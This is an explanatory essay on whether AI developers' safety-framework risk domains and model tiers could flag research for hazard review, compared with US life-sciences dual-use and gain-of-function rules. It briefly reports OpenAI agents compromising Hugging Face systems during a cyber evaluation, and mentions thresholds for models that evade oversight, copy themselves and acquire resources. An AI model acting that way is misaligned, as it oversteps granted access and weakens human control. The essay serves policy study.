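# Risk domains and model tiers in frontier safety frameworks as triggers for research review

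## What a trigger for research review is and what the frameworks contain

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model has them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have one. A framework covers a handful of risk domains, which are fields of possible severe harm such as biology and chemistry, cyber, or AI research and development (AI R&D). Within a domain, the developer sets capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. A model that has reached a threshold, or may have, gets a label called its model tier, such as OpenAI's High or Critical.

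The companies wrote these policies to decide which safeguards a model needs, but the domains and tiers might also help identify research that needs review. Some well-meant research is dangerous to publish, and laboratories, universities and conferences have no quick way to tell which AI projects deserve a careful look for this reason. The project's subject or the tier of the model it uses might be enough to tell, and a research team usually knows both before it has any results.

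### Hazard review and why it needs a trigger

Hazard review examines whether a research project or paper could help someone cause serious harm, and what to change or withhold. Reviewers work out what a malicious reader could do with the method that they couldn't have done anyway, which is the paper's uplift. They then consider whether the authors could leave out a dataset, hold back the code or redesign an experiment without losing the scientific point. This work is slow and needs specialists in the paper's field, since a virologist is little help with a paper on software exploits. Nobody can do it for every paper, so someone has to ask a quick question first, called the trigger, and pass on only the few projects for which the answer is yes.

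Some arithmetic shows what a trigger is up against. Suppose that a conference receives 10,000 papers and that 10 of them are hazardous. Suppose also that a trigger catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. (The numbers are invented.) The reviewers then receive 9 hazardous papers and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 flags in 100 are right. In general, if *b* is the base rate (the share of all papers that are hazardous), *s* the share of hazardous papers that the trigger catches and *f* the share of harmless papers that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

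*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, the share of flags that are right depends mostly on *f*. Halving the false alarms in the example nearly doubles that share, to about 3.5 in 100, while catching the tenth hazardous paper hardly changes it. A trigger that is wrong most of the time can still be worth having, because 500 papers are far fewer than 10,000 and a reviewer can dismiss many of them in minutes. But authors and reviewers will tolerate only so many false alarms, and a paper that the trigger misses gets no further review.

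The trigger also has to apply early, because by the time a paper exists, the team may have trained the dangerous model, collected the dangerous data and told many others in the field about the work. At the proposal stage there are no findings to judge, so the trigger can only use what the researchers already know, which is mostly what they plan to study and which models they will work with.

The two remaining candidates are a topic trigger, which sends a project to hazard review because of its subject, and a tier trigger, which sends it there because of the tier of the model that it studies, uses or produces. Those three relations to a model are easy to confuse, and whether a project needs review can depend on which one the trigger considers. Agronomists who use a Critical-tier model to write the code for a study of crop yields are applying a dangerous tool to a harmless purpose. Chemists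 who train a small open model on toxicity data may produce something dangerous from a model that no company would have put in any tier.

### Early proposals for AI

The life sciences faced this problem before AI did. US policy uses the term dual-use research of concern (DURC) for well-meant life-sciences research whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm, and its early rules started from a list of dangerous agents. In 2020 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian non-profit, called for a similar category for AI in its report on publication norms for responsible AI. It wrote the report for the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups that was consulting on how researchers should publish risky work.

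The Partnership on AI (2021) then issued *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, with six recommendations. It advised research leaders to review possible downstream consequences earlier in a project, and conferences to set up a separate process for evaluating papers by their risk. The advice on timing is harder to follow, because early in a project reviewers have only a plan to read.

Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis made the most direct proposal in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023). They suggested redefining biology's DURC criteria for large language models. They acknowledged that the approach had shown both advantages and drawbacks in biology, and they thought part of its value was political, in making society more aware of what generative AI does.

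Carrying out such a proposal requires an AI counterpart to the agent list, short enough that a person without deep expertise can compare it with a project description. Lists of roughly that form began to appear in the same year, though for another purpose. The version history of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, begins in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026).

### Domains and tiers in the current frameworks

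The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI adds a capability to this list only if the risk meets five conditions. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, and evaluations must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it with tools from around 2021 and no frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The High tier covers capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and the Critical tier covers capabilities that open routes without ready precedent.

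Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) is built mainly around Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google traces the foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the minimal set of capabilities the model would need. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower and cover harm that is significant but not severe. Google calls its threshold for harmful manipulation, one of the four domains, exploratory.

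Anthropic also uses capability thresholds, but its best-known labels, AI Safety Levels (ASLs), refer to sets of safeguards. ASL-3 consists of a Security Standard, which protects the model from theft, and a Deployment Standard, which protects it from misuse. Anthropic's 2024 plans for the Deployment Standard had four layers: control over who gets which kind of access, classifiers that filter requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its restrictions. An "ASL-3 model" is therefore a model behind ASL-3 safeguards, and readers who want to know what it can do need to check the threshold that led Anthropic to apply them.

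| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and version | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3 (May 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Domains | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons; AI R&D | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN); cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning R&D and misalignment |
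| Names of tiers | High and Critical | Named capability thresholds; ASL labels for the safeguards | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels |
| Who assigns the tier | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders; OpenAI's leadership has the final say on its recommendations | Anthropic itself; its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of the Risk Reports | Google itself, with outside experts as needed; an internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
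| When | Before each covered deployment; at a checkpoint during development if forecasts justify it | In Risk Reports on all deployed models, with off-cycle updates on single models | Before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and again after a substantial modification |
| What follows | High: security controls during development and safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development as well | ASL-3 standards at certain thresholds, as described in 2024; since version 3.0, Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety goals | Security for the model weights; mitigations before deployment; a safety case at Critical Capability Levels |

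The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that elects part of Anthropic's board. The entry on Anthropic's risk domains comes from the company's published notes on successive versions of its framework, which mention thresholds for weapons and AI R&D but not for cyber.

The frameworks classify autonomy, a model's ability to act at length without human direction, in different ways. OpenAI split up its Model Autonomy category in version 2 of its framework. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category. Long-range autonomy and the ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources became Research Categories, for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and has set no High or Critical thresholds. Google covers autonomy under misalignment, with a Tracked Capability Level for models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out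 their significantly undermining human control. Anthropic has tied autonomy to AI R&D. Before the February 2026 rewrite of its framework, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case about the risks from models that pursue misaligned goals if a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold.

OpenAI's framework has no autonomy tier, so a study of autonomous agents could not set off a trigger based on one. The study could set off a topic trigger if that trigger covered the framework's Research Categories as well as its Tracked Categories.

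The frameworks also classify other subjects differently. OpenAI dropped persuasion from version 2 of its framework, saying it did not fit the criteria for severe harm, while Google treats harmful manipulation as a full domain. A paper on how well chatbots change political opinions would therefore fall within Google's list but not OpenAI's. Google includes nuclear and radiological risks in its CBRN domain, while OpenAI treats them as a Research Category, partly because nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting.

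The risks covered differ even between OpenAI's own lists. In May 2026 the company published a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. It covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so it restores persuasion and gives autonomy three tiers, most of them still exploratory. Its bar for harm is also much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Someone building a topic trigger would still have to choose between the two lists, and the newer one would flag more papers because it is broader.

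These texts can all change. Anthropic put four new versions into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, so a team that proposed a project that January, under version 2.2, would have seen the rules change four times by June. Some changes were small but would matter to a trigger. Version 3.0 described AI R&D capability as AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either the progress in what AI systems can do or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant progress in what AI systems can do. A paper reporting that AI tools had doubled its authors' output would have looked like a threshold case under the productivity reading, but not under the one Anthropic intended.

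OpenAI also promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment, in a post titled *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). No successor to the framework appears among the posts dated 7 October to 9 November 2026 on OpenAI's *Safety* page.

### Rules for models rather than papers

All these rules govern models or their deployment. OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Its examples are a frontier model planned for release; an agent, even one for internal use only, that substantially extends the capability frontier; an existing model whose weights OpenAI releases or that it opens to fine-tuning; and a smaller or updated model that proves unexpectedly capable. The examples do not include papers. The framework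 comes closest to covering publication in its disclosure rules, under which OpenAI may redact reports of its own test results to protect safety or intellectual property.

How much of the research phase the rules cover depends on the tier and the company. At High, OpenAI wants security controls in place during development and the remaining safeguards before deployment. At Critical, it requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans to release the model. Version 2 of its framework also requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified what would meet the Critical standard. By September 2026, OpenAI had designated its new flagship, Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model to get that label (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

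When a model reaches a misuse threshold in the CBRN, cyber or manipulation domain, Google requires deployment mitigations only for external deployment and explicitly exempts internal deployment and further development. It requires security for the model's weights separately, without waiting for a release. Google also judges that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now to prevent misuse by its own staff. For machine-learning R&D and misalignment, deployment mitigations apply earlier because they also cover high-risk internal deployments.

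A Google researcher studying an unreleased model that has reached the cyber threshold may find a new way of getting exploits out of it. The paper may be more useful to an attacker than the model itself, which the attacker cannot reach. Yet the misuse rules call for no deployment mitigation at that point, and they don't cover the paper because the framework exists to control risks from models. Research review could therefore borrow the framework's classification of models, but not the responses attached to each tier. Halting development, for example, is a sensible response to a model that can attack hardened systems unaided, but not to a manuscript that should be read before publication.

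No organisation appears to have used framework domains or tiers to select papers for hazard review. The closest thing is a set of security rules that OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2026. Its agents had compromised systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while running a cyber evaluation. OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Its strictest safeguards now apply to workloads that involve Astra and to all other cyber-related workloads.

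That rule combines both triggers. It covers a job because of the model (Astra, which may be Critical) or the subject (cyber, whatever the model). It also applies before results exist. But it governs where and how an experiment may run, so a job that meets the isolation requirements can go ahead even if its write-up would greatly help attackers. In mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, with safety and alignment work first in the queue. A flag can hold up research for weeks if it leads to a security migration, but it need not if it leads only to an hour of expert reading.

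### The case for borrowing them, and the first objection

The domains and tiers are attractive as triggers mainly because they already exist. They are also public, so a university author and a company reviewer can consult the same text. The lists differ slightly, but all three companies' frameworks include biology, chemistry and AI R&D, and a flag that reads "cyber, High" would already mean something to people at several laboratories. The companies also employ staff who have developed threat models for these domains and regularly judge whether a piece of help would matter to a given kind of attacker, which is a skill hazard review requires.

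OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every covered model before deployment. If the results leave doubt, its Safety Advisory Group can order a "deep dive" with expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. Google sets alert thresholds to detect when a model may be approaching a Critical Capability Level, and then evaluates the model more closely. A trigger for research review would also work in two steps, with a flagged project going on to a hazard review. OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold but cannot establish that it has. Similarly, a flag on a paper would justify a closer look but would not establish that the work is hazardous.

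The first objection is that a tier describes what a finished model can do, while a research proposal describes work that hasn't been done and often won't produce a model. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, for example, concerns the help a model gives a novice. A paper may instead offer a dataset or an attack technique, which gives uplift to whoever reads it. Reviewers also have no evaluation suite to run on a dataset that nobody has collected yet.

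This objection hardly applies if a team plans to study or use a model that a company has already tested and released, because the tier is already public when the project is proposed. It applies fully when the project will produce the model, because the tier is then one of the results of the research. A natural shortcut is to give the new model its parent's tier. OpenAI does roughly this. Models that it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a parent below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This seems reasonable for routine product updates. But as a trigger for research review, it would miss a fine-tuning project meant to add a dangerous ability to a harmless parent, unless someone already suspected the result and invoked the exception.

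Tier triggers can also miss papers that change what existing models can do. OpenAI treats any one-off test of a frontier model as a lower bound on its abilities, because better prompting, better tools and further training keep drawing out more of them. It says it watches for such advances and reassesses its evaluations as needed. Many of these advances are published as research papers. Such a paper can push a model over a threshold while the model keeps its old tier, and a trigger based on that tier will miss the change.

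A topic trigger avoids most of this because it needs only the subject of the research, but it can be too broad. Cyber alone covers exploit generation, but also spam filters, secure compilers and a large literature that only makes computers safer. Because few papers in a domain warrant review, a trigger that fires on the whole domain could easily produce far more false flags than correct ones.

### Four questions for a real project

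These considerations are hard to weigh in the abstract. A better test is to take a real project and use four questions to work out what each trigger would have done.

1. What did the researchers know when they proposed the project?
2. Would a topic trigger have fired?
3. Would a tier trigger have fired, and on whose tier?
4. Would the flag have come before the decision that mattered?

A trigger for research review must rely on what the researchers know before they start, because a trigger that needs the results comes too late. This knowledge includes the subject, the models and the intended method, and sometimes an explicit suspicion of danger. If the researchers first noticed the hazard halfway through, a form they filled in at the start would not have mentioned it.

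The topic trigger applies when the proposal, in the words its authors would naturally have used, falls within a domain that the frameworks name. A reader who interprets the biological and chemical domain too widely would have to flag almost any project in chemistry.

Applying the tier trigger requires knowing which model had the tier (such as "High"), whether the team was studying that model, working with it or building it, and whether the company had assigned the tier by then. Many academic projects may have no tier at all, since the frameworks bind only the companies that publish them and cover only those companies' models.

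The decision that matters varies by case. It may be whether to run an experiment, if running it creates the dangerous object. Often it is whether to post the code, publish the weights or print the full method. A flag at submission comes too late to stop an experiment but can still keep a dataset out of an appendix. Unless an evaluation asks whether the trigger fired before the decision that mattered, it could credit a trigger for flagging a project too late for anyone to act.

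All the answers are judgements made in hindsight, which makes the triggers look more effective, because a project's subject seems like an obvious warning once everyone knows the project turned up something dangerous. Research proposals are rarely public, so what the researchers knew at the outset has to be inferred from what they wrote at the end, when they had reasons to present themselves as careful or surprised. The projects worth asking about are also the ones that became known for their hazards or for how the researchers handled them. These cases can show that a trigger would have missed a dangerous project, but not how often it would have fired on the thousands of ordinary papers that determine the false alarm rate, *f* in the formula above.

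## How United States life-sciences rules moved from listed agents to outcomes

In March 2012 the United States government introduced a trigger for reviewing risky biology research that scientists could apply before they had any results. The trigger combined a list of 15 dangerous agents (microbes and toxins) with a list of seven effects an experiment might have on them. The government revised its rules several times, then in July 2026 dropped the list of agents and told scientists to judge the likely outcomes of their work instead.

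### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The policy appeared in the middle of a public dispute over experiments with H5N1 bird flu. Akst, in *Risky Research Review*, reported that it took effect at once and that federal agencies would have to review every study they funded on the 15 agents, whether proposed or already under way. Hebbeler, in *U.S. Government Policy Regarding Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research*, a set of slides from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), reduced the procedure to three questions:

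1. Does the research involve one of the 15 agents?
2. Does it aim to produce one of the seven effects?
3. Does it meet the definition of DURC?

A project needed extra oversight and a plan for reducing its risks only if the answer was yes each time.

Most of the agents are notorious. The list has the bacteria behind anthrax, plague and tularaemia; two *Burkholderia* species, which cause glanders and melioidosis; botulinum toxin and the bacteria that make it; the Ebola and Marburg viruses; both smallpox viruses; highly pathogenic bird flu; the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus; and two livestock viruses, foot-and-mouth and rinderpest. An experiment has one of the seven effects if it

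1. makes the agent more harmful;
2. disrupts immunity to it, or weakens a vaccine against it, without a clinical or agricultural justification;
3. makes it resistant to useful drugs or other protection, or harder to detect;
4. makes it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changes which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. makes a host population more susceptible to it; or
7. creates or revives a listed agent that is extinct or eradicated.

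The *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2014) kept both lists and gave universities and other federally funded institutions some of the screening. It covered projects that used a listed agent and produced, aimed to produce or could "be reasonably anticipated to produce" a listed effect.

Requiring both conditions exempts much ordinary science from review. A hospital laboratory that tests a faster diagnostic for anthrax works with a listed agent but does not make it more dangerous. Molecular biologists routinely insert antibiotic-resistance genes into harmless bacteria to tell which cells have taken up a piece of DNA. That resembles the third effect, but the bacteria are not on the list. The agent condition alone would have sent the diagnostic to review, and the effect condition alone would have sent a large share of routine cloning work.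 With both, the false alarm rate is the share of harmless projects that use a listed agent, multiplied by the share of those that also seem likely to produce an effect. However, the rule misses dangerous projects that meet only one condition.

Scientists could answer both questions when they wrote the proposal. They knew which organism they would work with, and separate "select agent" regulations already controlled who could possess, use or transfer these 15. The effects took more thought, but a team that wanted to make a virus more transmissible had to state that aim in its grant application. Only the third question, whether the work was DURC, required anyone to estimate how much harm might follow. Specialists therefore had to make this harder judgement only on the few projects that had already met two easily checked conditions.

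The U.S. government knew that the scope was narrow. In 2014 it promised to consider adding agents and types of experiment, and it told institutions that research outside the lists could also be dual use research of concern (DURC) and that they were free to review it. To make the DURC label easier to accept, the government stressed that it was not a negative judgement and did not generally mean that scientists should stop the work or keep it unpublished.

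### A late review and a surprising result

The 2011 dispute concerned two versions of H5N1 that could spread between ferrets through the air, one produced by Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. The teams wanted to learn whether the virus could become transmissible among mammals, so the danger was part of the research question. Yet the review that mattered began only after the papers had reached *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, recommended that the journals omit details of the methods. In March 2012 it dropped that advice for revised versions, and both papers were published that year. By the time of the review, the viruses already existed and other scientists had heard about them, so reviewers could change only the text.

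Both projects would have qualified for review under the 2012 rules when they were proposed. The rules list highly pathogenic bird flu, and the teams' stated aims matched the listed effects on transmissibility and host range. This is a weak test of the rules, because the government issued them during the dispute and could hardly have left out H5N1.

Officials also began reviewing such work earlier. The US health department started requiring a review by specialists from several fields before funding research likely to produce H5N1 that spreads among mammals by the respiratory route. Hebbeler noted that it later added H7N9, another bird flu. The advisory board lost influence over individual papers. Its April 2012 charter no longer let it review specific experiments, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017).

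The mousepox paper of 2001 came from research in Australia on an infectious contraceptive to control wild mice, a serious farm pest there. Scientists including Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw gave the mousepox virus a gene for interleukin-4, a protein that helps regulate the immune system, hoping for a stronger antibody response. The modified virus killed many vaccinated mice and mice from strains that normally survive mousepox. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the result raised the question of whether the same change to smallpox would defeat the vaccine.

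The 2012 checklist would have missed this project for two reasons. Mousepox is not among the 15 agents, and the proposal would have described a way to make mice infertile, so the researchers would have had no reason to report that they expected to disrupt immunity. A longer list would have fixed only the first problem. To catch unexpected effects, the rules need to apply again when results come in. The 2014 rule did cover research that "produces" an effect, whatever the researchers had intended, but only for listed agents.

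### Criticism of the list

By 2017, speakers at meetings of the National Academies had called the rules too broad, because much work with the listed agents and experiments is harmless, and too narrow, because unlisted experiments can also be dangerous. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan asked about gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, and about technologies that nobody had thought of yet.

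Speakers at the same meetings gave reasons to doubt that journals could fill the gap. Philip Campbell of *Nature* said that six papers from 2015 and 2016 had seemed to need a technical risk assessment, and that the journal had rejected none of them because of risk. The six may all have been safe to publish, or the journal may have had no good alternative to publishing. *Nature* had decided in 2012 not to remove key findings or send them only to selected readers, partly because nobody could say who would hold the withheld data or decide who could see it. Imperiale thought that editors and peer reviewers lacked the training to recognise DURC, and he wanted funding agencies to identify such projects at the start. Inder Verma of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* pointed out that papers on preprint servers become public before any outside review.

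The government also wrote rules for particular viruses. In October 2014 it stopped funding new gain-of-function studies, which give an organism a new or stronger ability, if they might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals by the respiratory route. A 2017 framework let funding resume and had a health department panel vet the riskiest experiments. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported a long-standing complaint that these rules had not really restricted the most dangerous work.

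In May 2024 OSTP combined the separate rules into one policy covering DURC and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Institutions had prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more pathogenic or more transmissible. The order also listed covered activities, similar to the earlier list of effects, and called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

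The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, stopped accepting applications for such work two days later and withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy. In July 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered. The 120 days ended in early September 2025, and the replacement came more than ten months later.

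### The July 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the administration released it on 28 July. The government describes it as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach", but its seven central outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects of 2012. The small changes include the removal of the exception for work with a clinical or agricultural justification, and a footnote that adds mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules.

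The larger change is to the other half of the test, which now covers any "biological agent" instead of the 15 listed agents. The term means almost any microbe, infectious material or toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or equipment, or damage the environment. Mousepox and a fungus that attacks wheat would both count. To limit the scope, the policy applies only if the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences" for public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its example for public health is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The consequences can also include an information hazard, which is harm that comes from the knowledge itself.

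There are still two conditions, but scientists can no longer settle either by looking up a name on a list. A team that makes a common disease-causing bacterium resistant to a drug meets both the agent and outcome parts of the definition. Whether the project needs review then depends only on someone's estimate of its consequences for society.

The policy then classifies risky projects by how likely they are to produce one of the seven outcomes. Dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research is intended to produce such an outcome, does produce one, or carries a substantial risk of doing so. Potential DGOF research "could potentially result in" one.

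| | Potential DGOF research | DGOF research |
|---|---|---|
| Federal funding | Allowed if an independent review body finds that it does not meet the DGOF definition | Prohibited |
| If scientists recognise it during a funded project | Halt, analyse risks and benefits, and inform the funding agency | Halt immediately and notify the institution's contact, its review committee and the funding agency within 24 hours |

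Under the policy's definitions, research has "the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not put a number on "non-trivial" or "substantial", although the difference between them can decide whether a project is funded or banned. The H5N1 experiments sought greater transmissibility, so they would be prohibited. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, written for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson (2026) cites Fouchier's and Kawaoka's work as an example of what the government will no longer fund.

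Before seeking federal money, the lead scientist on a proposal, whom the policy calls the principal investigator, must decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies the application. If the project may be DGOF or potential DGOF, the investigator and a committee of at least five scientists write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The funding agency checks the attestations of proposals it is considering and looks for risky projects the institution missed. Potential DGOF projects still under consideration need a full assessment and a plan that changes the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place. These go to a single independent review body for the whole government, which should make its recommendation within 90 calendar days where practicable, though urgent cases can be reviewed in 30.

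For projects whose investigators answered no, the main later check is an audit, in which the review body may examine a random sample of up to 25 per cent of all negative attestations each year. In a hypothetical year with 10,000 negative attestations, 10 of them wrong, an audit at the maximum rate would cover 2,500 files but include on average only two or three of the wrong ones. Random audits do more to deter an institution that misreports repeatedly. If it files five false attestations, the chance that at least one falls in the sample at that rate is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 per cent, though the auditors would still have to recognise the problem.

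An investigator who deliberately files a false attestation can lose federal research funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. But researchers also have a stronger incentive to answer no than before, because a yes can now end the project, whereas under the 2014 rules it led to extra oversight and a plan to reduce the risk. A trigger that relies on honest answers works less well under these conditions, and one designed for AI papers would have the same problem.

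The duty to halt and notify addresses the mousepox case. Even an investigator who has attested that a project is not DGOF must stop the experiment and report it within a day if a result suggests that it may be, whichever organism is involved. The rules for publication are much less strict. They advise journals to consider a review procedure for potential DGOF papers, and authors to describe their precautions in a cover letter if the journal wants them to.

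Funding agencies have 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. Counted from the date on the policy, the 120 days end in mid-November 2026. Another passage gives departments 180 days to issue their own implementation guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that research NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stays paused until both the guidance and the review body exist. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page listed several notices about the policy but no implementation guidance. NIH's August draft biosafety policy is a separate project on laboratory containment and practice.

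### Purely computational research

The 2026 policy applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify a biological agent in a way that meets either definition, even if the idea for the agent came from computational (*in silico*) work. The policy does not ban purely computational research, such as building biological models and software or designing new agents with them, "unless it involves an entity of concern". Entities of concern are foreign countries, institutions and individuals that US officials are to list.

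The ban therefore doesn't cover a team in Boston that only designs a more transmissible virus on a computer, but it would apply once the team proposed to build the virus. If the team had a partner on the list of entities, the design work alone would be prohibited. Whether computational work is allowed thus still depends on a list, but the list is now of organisations instead of microbes.

Research that is not prohibited may still have to be screened. The policy counts bioinformatics as life-sciences research and requires federally funded institutions to evaluate all their life-sciences research against its definitions. But both DGOF definitions begin with "research with a biological agent", and a project that exists only as code has no agent in the laboratory. The agencies will need to clarify in their guidance whether investigators on such a project have anything to report.

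OSTP will also convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI overlap. The policy gives the group no other task, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* described it as a new oversight body that would review how scientists use the technology. Papers on biological AI models therefore fall largely outside the strictest research rules the United States has had, at least until someone proposes to make something a model has designed.

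### Flagging papers by their text

All these rules depend on people to judge whether their own projects meet the definitions. Two groups have tried using software to find dual-use papers from titles and abstracts.

In the 2019 poster *Automated Recognition of Dual Use Publications*, Caswell, Ting and colleagues from Sandia National Laboratories and the University of Illinois trained two standard classifiers on 272 abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Experts had labelled each abstract as either of no concern or at least potentially dual use research of concern (DURC). The team represented each abstract by its word frequencies, giving more weight to words that were rare across the collection. They split the abstracts into five parts and tested the classifiers on each part after training them on the other four.

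The models reached about 90 per cent. The poster describes this figure in one place as accuracy, the share of all abstracts labelled correctly, and in another as detection, the share of DURC abstracts caught. When hazards are rare, the two measures are very different. More usefully, the poster reports that text beyond the experts' list of DURC terms was essential for classifying abstracts well and limiting false positives, so a simple keyword search would have done worse.

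The other study is much larger but has weaker labels. For *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 52,713 preprints posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. They searched the titles and abstracts for mentions of dangerous agents, certain laboratory techniques or policy terms, which left 2,361 papers, or 4.5 per cent. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, then scored each of the 1,000 most recent papers three times, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria came from DURC rules and three from the rules on pandemic pathogens. The team devised the other five to pick out operational detail such as production methods. An average of 3 or more on any criterion counted as a flag.

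It flagged 232 of the 1,000. Of these, 114 met a DURC criterion and 142 met a pandemic criterion, and some met both. If the older papers followed the same pattern, the two stages together would flag about 550 preprints, or roughly 1 per cent of the whole collection. This is a rough guide to how the 2012 structure works on real papers, because the study also screens for an agent first and an effect second. But its keyword list is far longer than 15 agents, so more papers reach the second stage than would have under the old rules.

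No one knows how many of the 232 flagged papers are dangerous, because experts have not checked the flags on any large scale. The study therefore gives neither the share of hazardous papers it caught nor the share of harmless papers it flagged. One flagged paper investigates how a bat coronavirus might spill over into people, which Sharma and colleagues describe as a legitimate public health goal. Their two control groups, 500 bioRxiv papers that had not matched the keywords and 500 random papers from other sciences, both scored close to zero. This shows that the scoring can separate virology from unrelated research, but it doesn't test whether the scoring can separate risky virology from ordinary virology, as a trigger must.

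The scores were also unstable. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between repeated runs, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for exploratory work. GPT-4.1 reached 0.8 on none of the 17 criteria and 0.67 on only eight. When the team gave the screened papers to another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, the average score fell from 1.16 to 0.19. A trigger based on such scores could flag very different numbers of papers depending on the model used. The label for the fourth DURC criterion is also inconsistent. It is altered host range in the instructions to the model and enhanced transmissibility in the table of agreement scores.

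Even a classifier with well-tested scores would run into the base-rate problem. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 papers are hazardous, and the classifier correctly classifies about 90 per cent of both the hazardous papers (its sensitivity) and the harmless ones (its specificity).

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Passed | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

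This classifier labels 90 per cent of the papers correctly, but only about one in twelve of its flags is right. A program that flagged nothing would label 99 per cent correctly and would be useless. The 90 per cent figure on the Sandia poster is therefore a poor guide to how the models would perform on a stream of new submissions, where hazardous papers are far rarer than in a set assembled to study them.

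If a second check has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, flagging only the papers that fail both leaves 81 hazardous and 99 harmless papers, so 45 per cent of the flags are right. False alarms fall by nine-tenths, but the number of missed hazardous papers rises from 10 to 19. In practice, the two checks would often misjudge the same papers, so the gain would be smaller. The same trade-off explains why the government could use simple questions in 2012. Neither the agent nor the effect alone is a strong sign of danger, but requiring both left few enough cases for specialists to read.

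### Lists or outcomes

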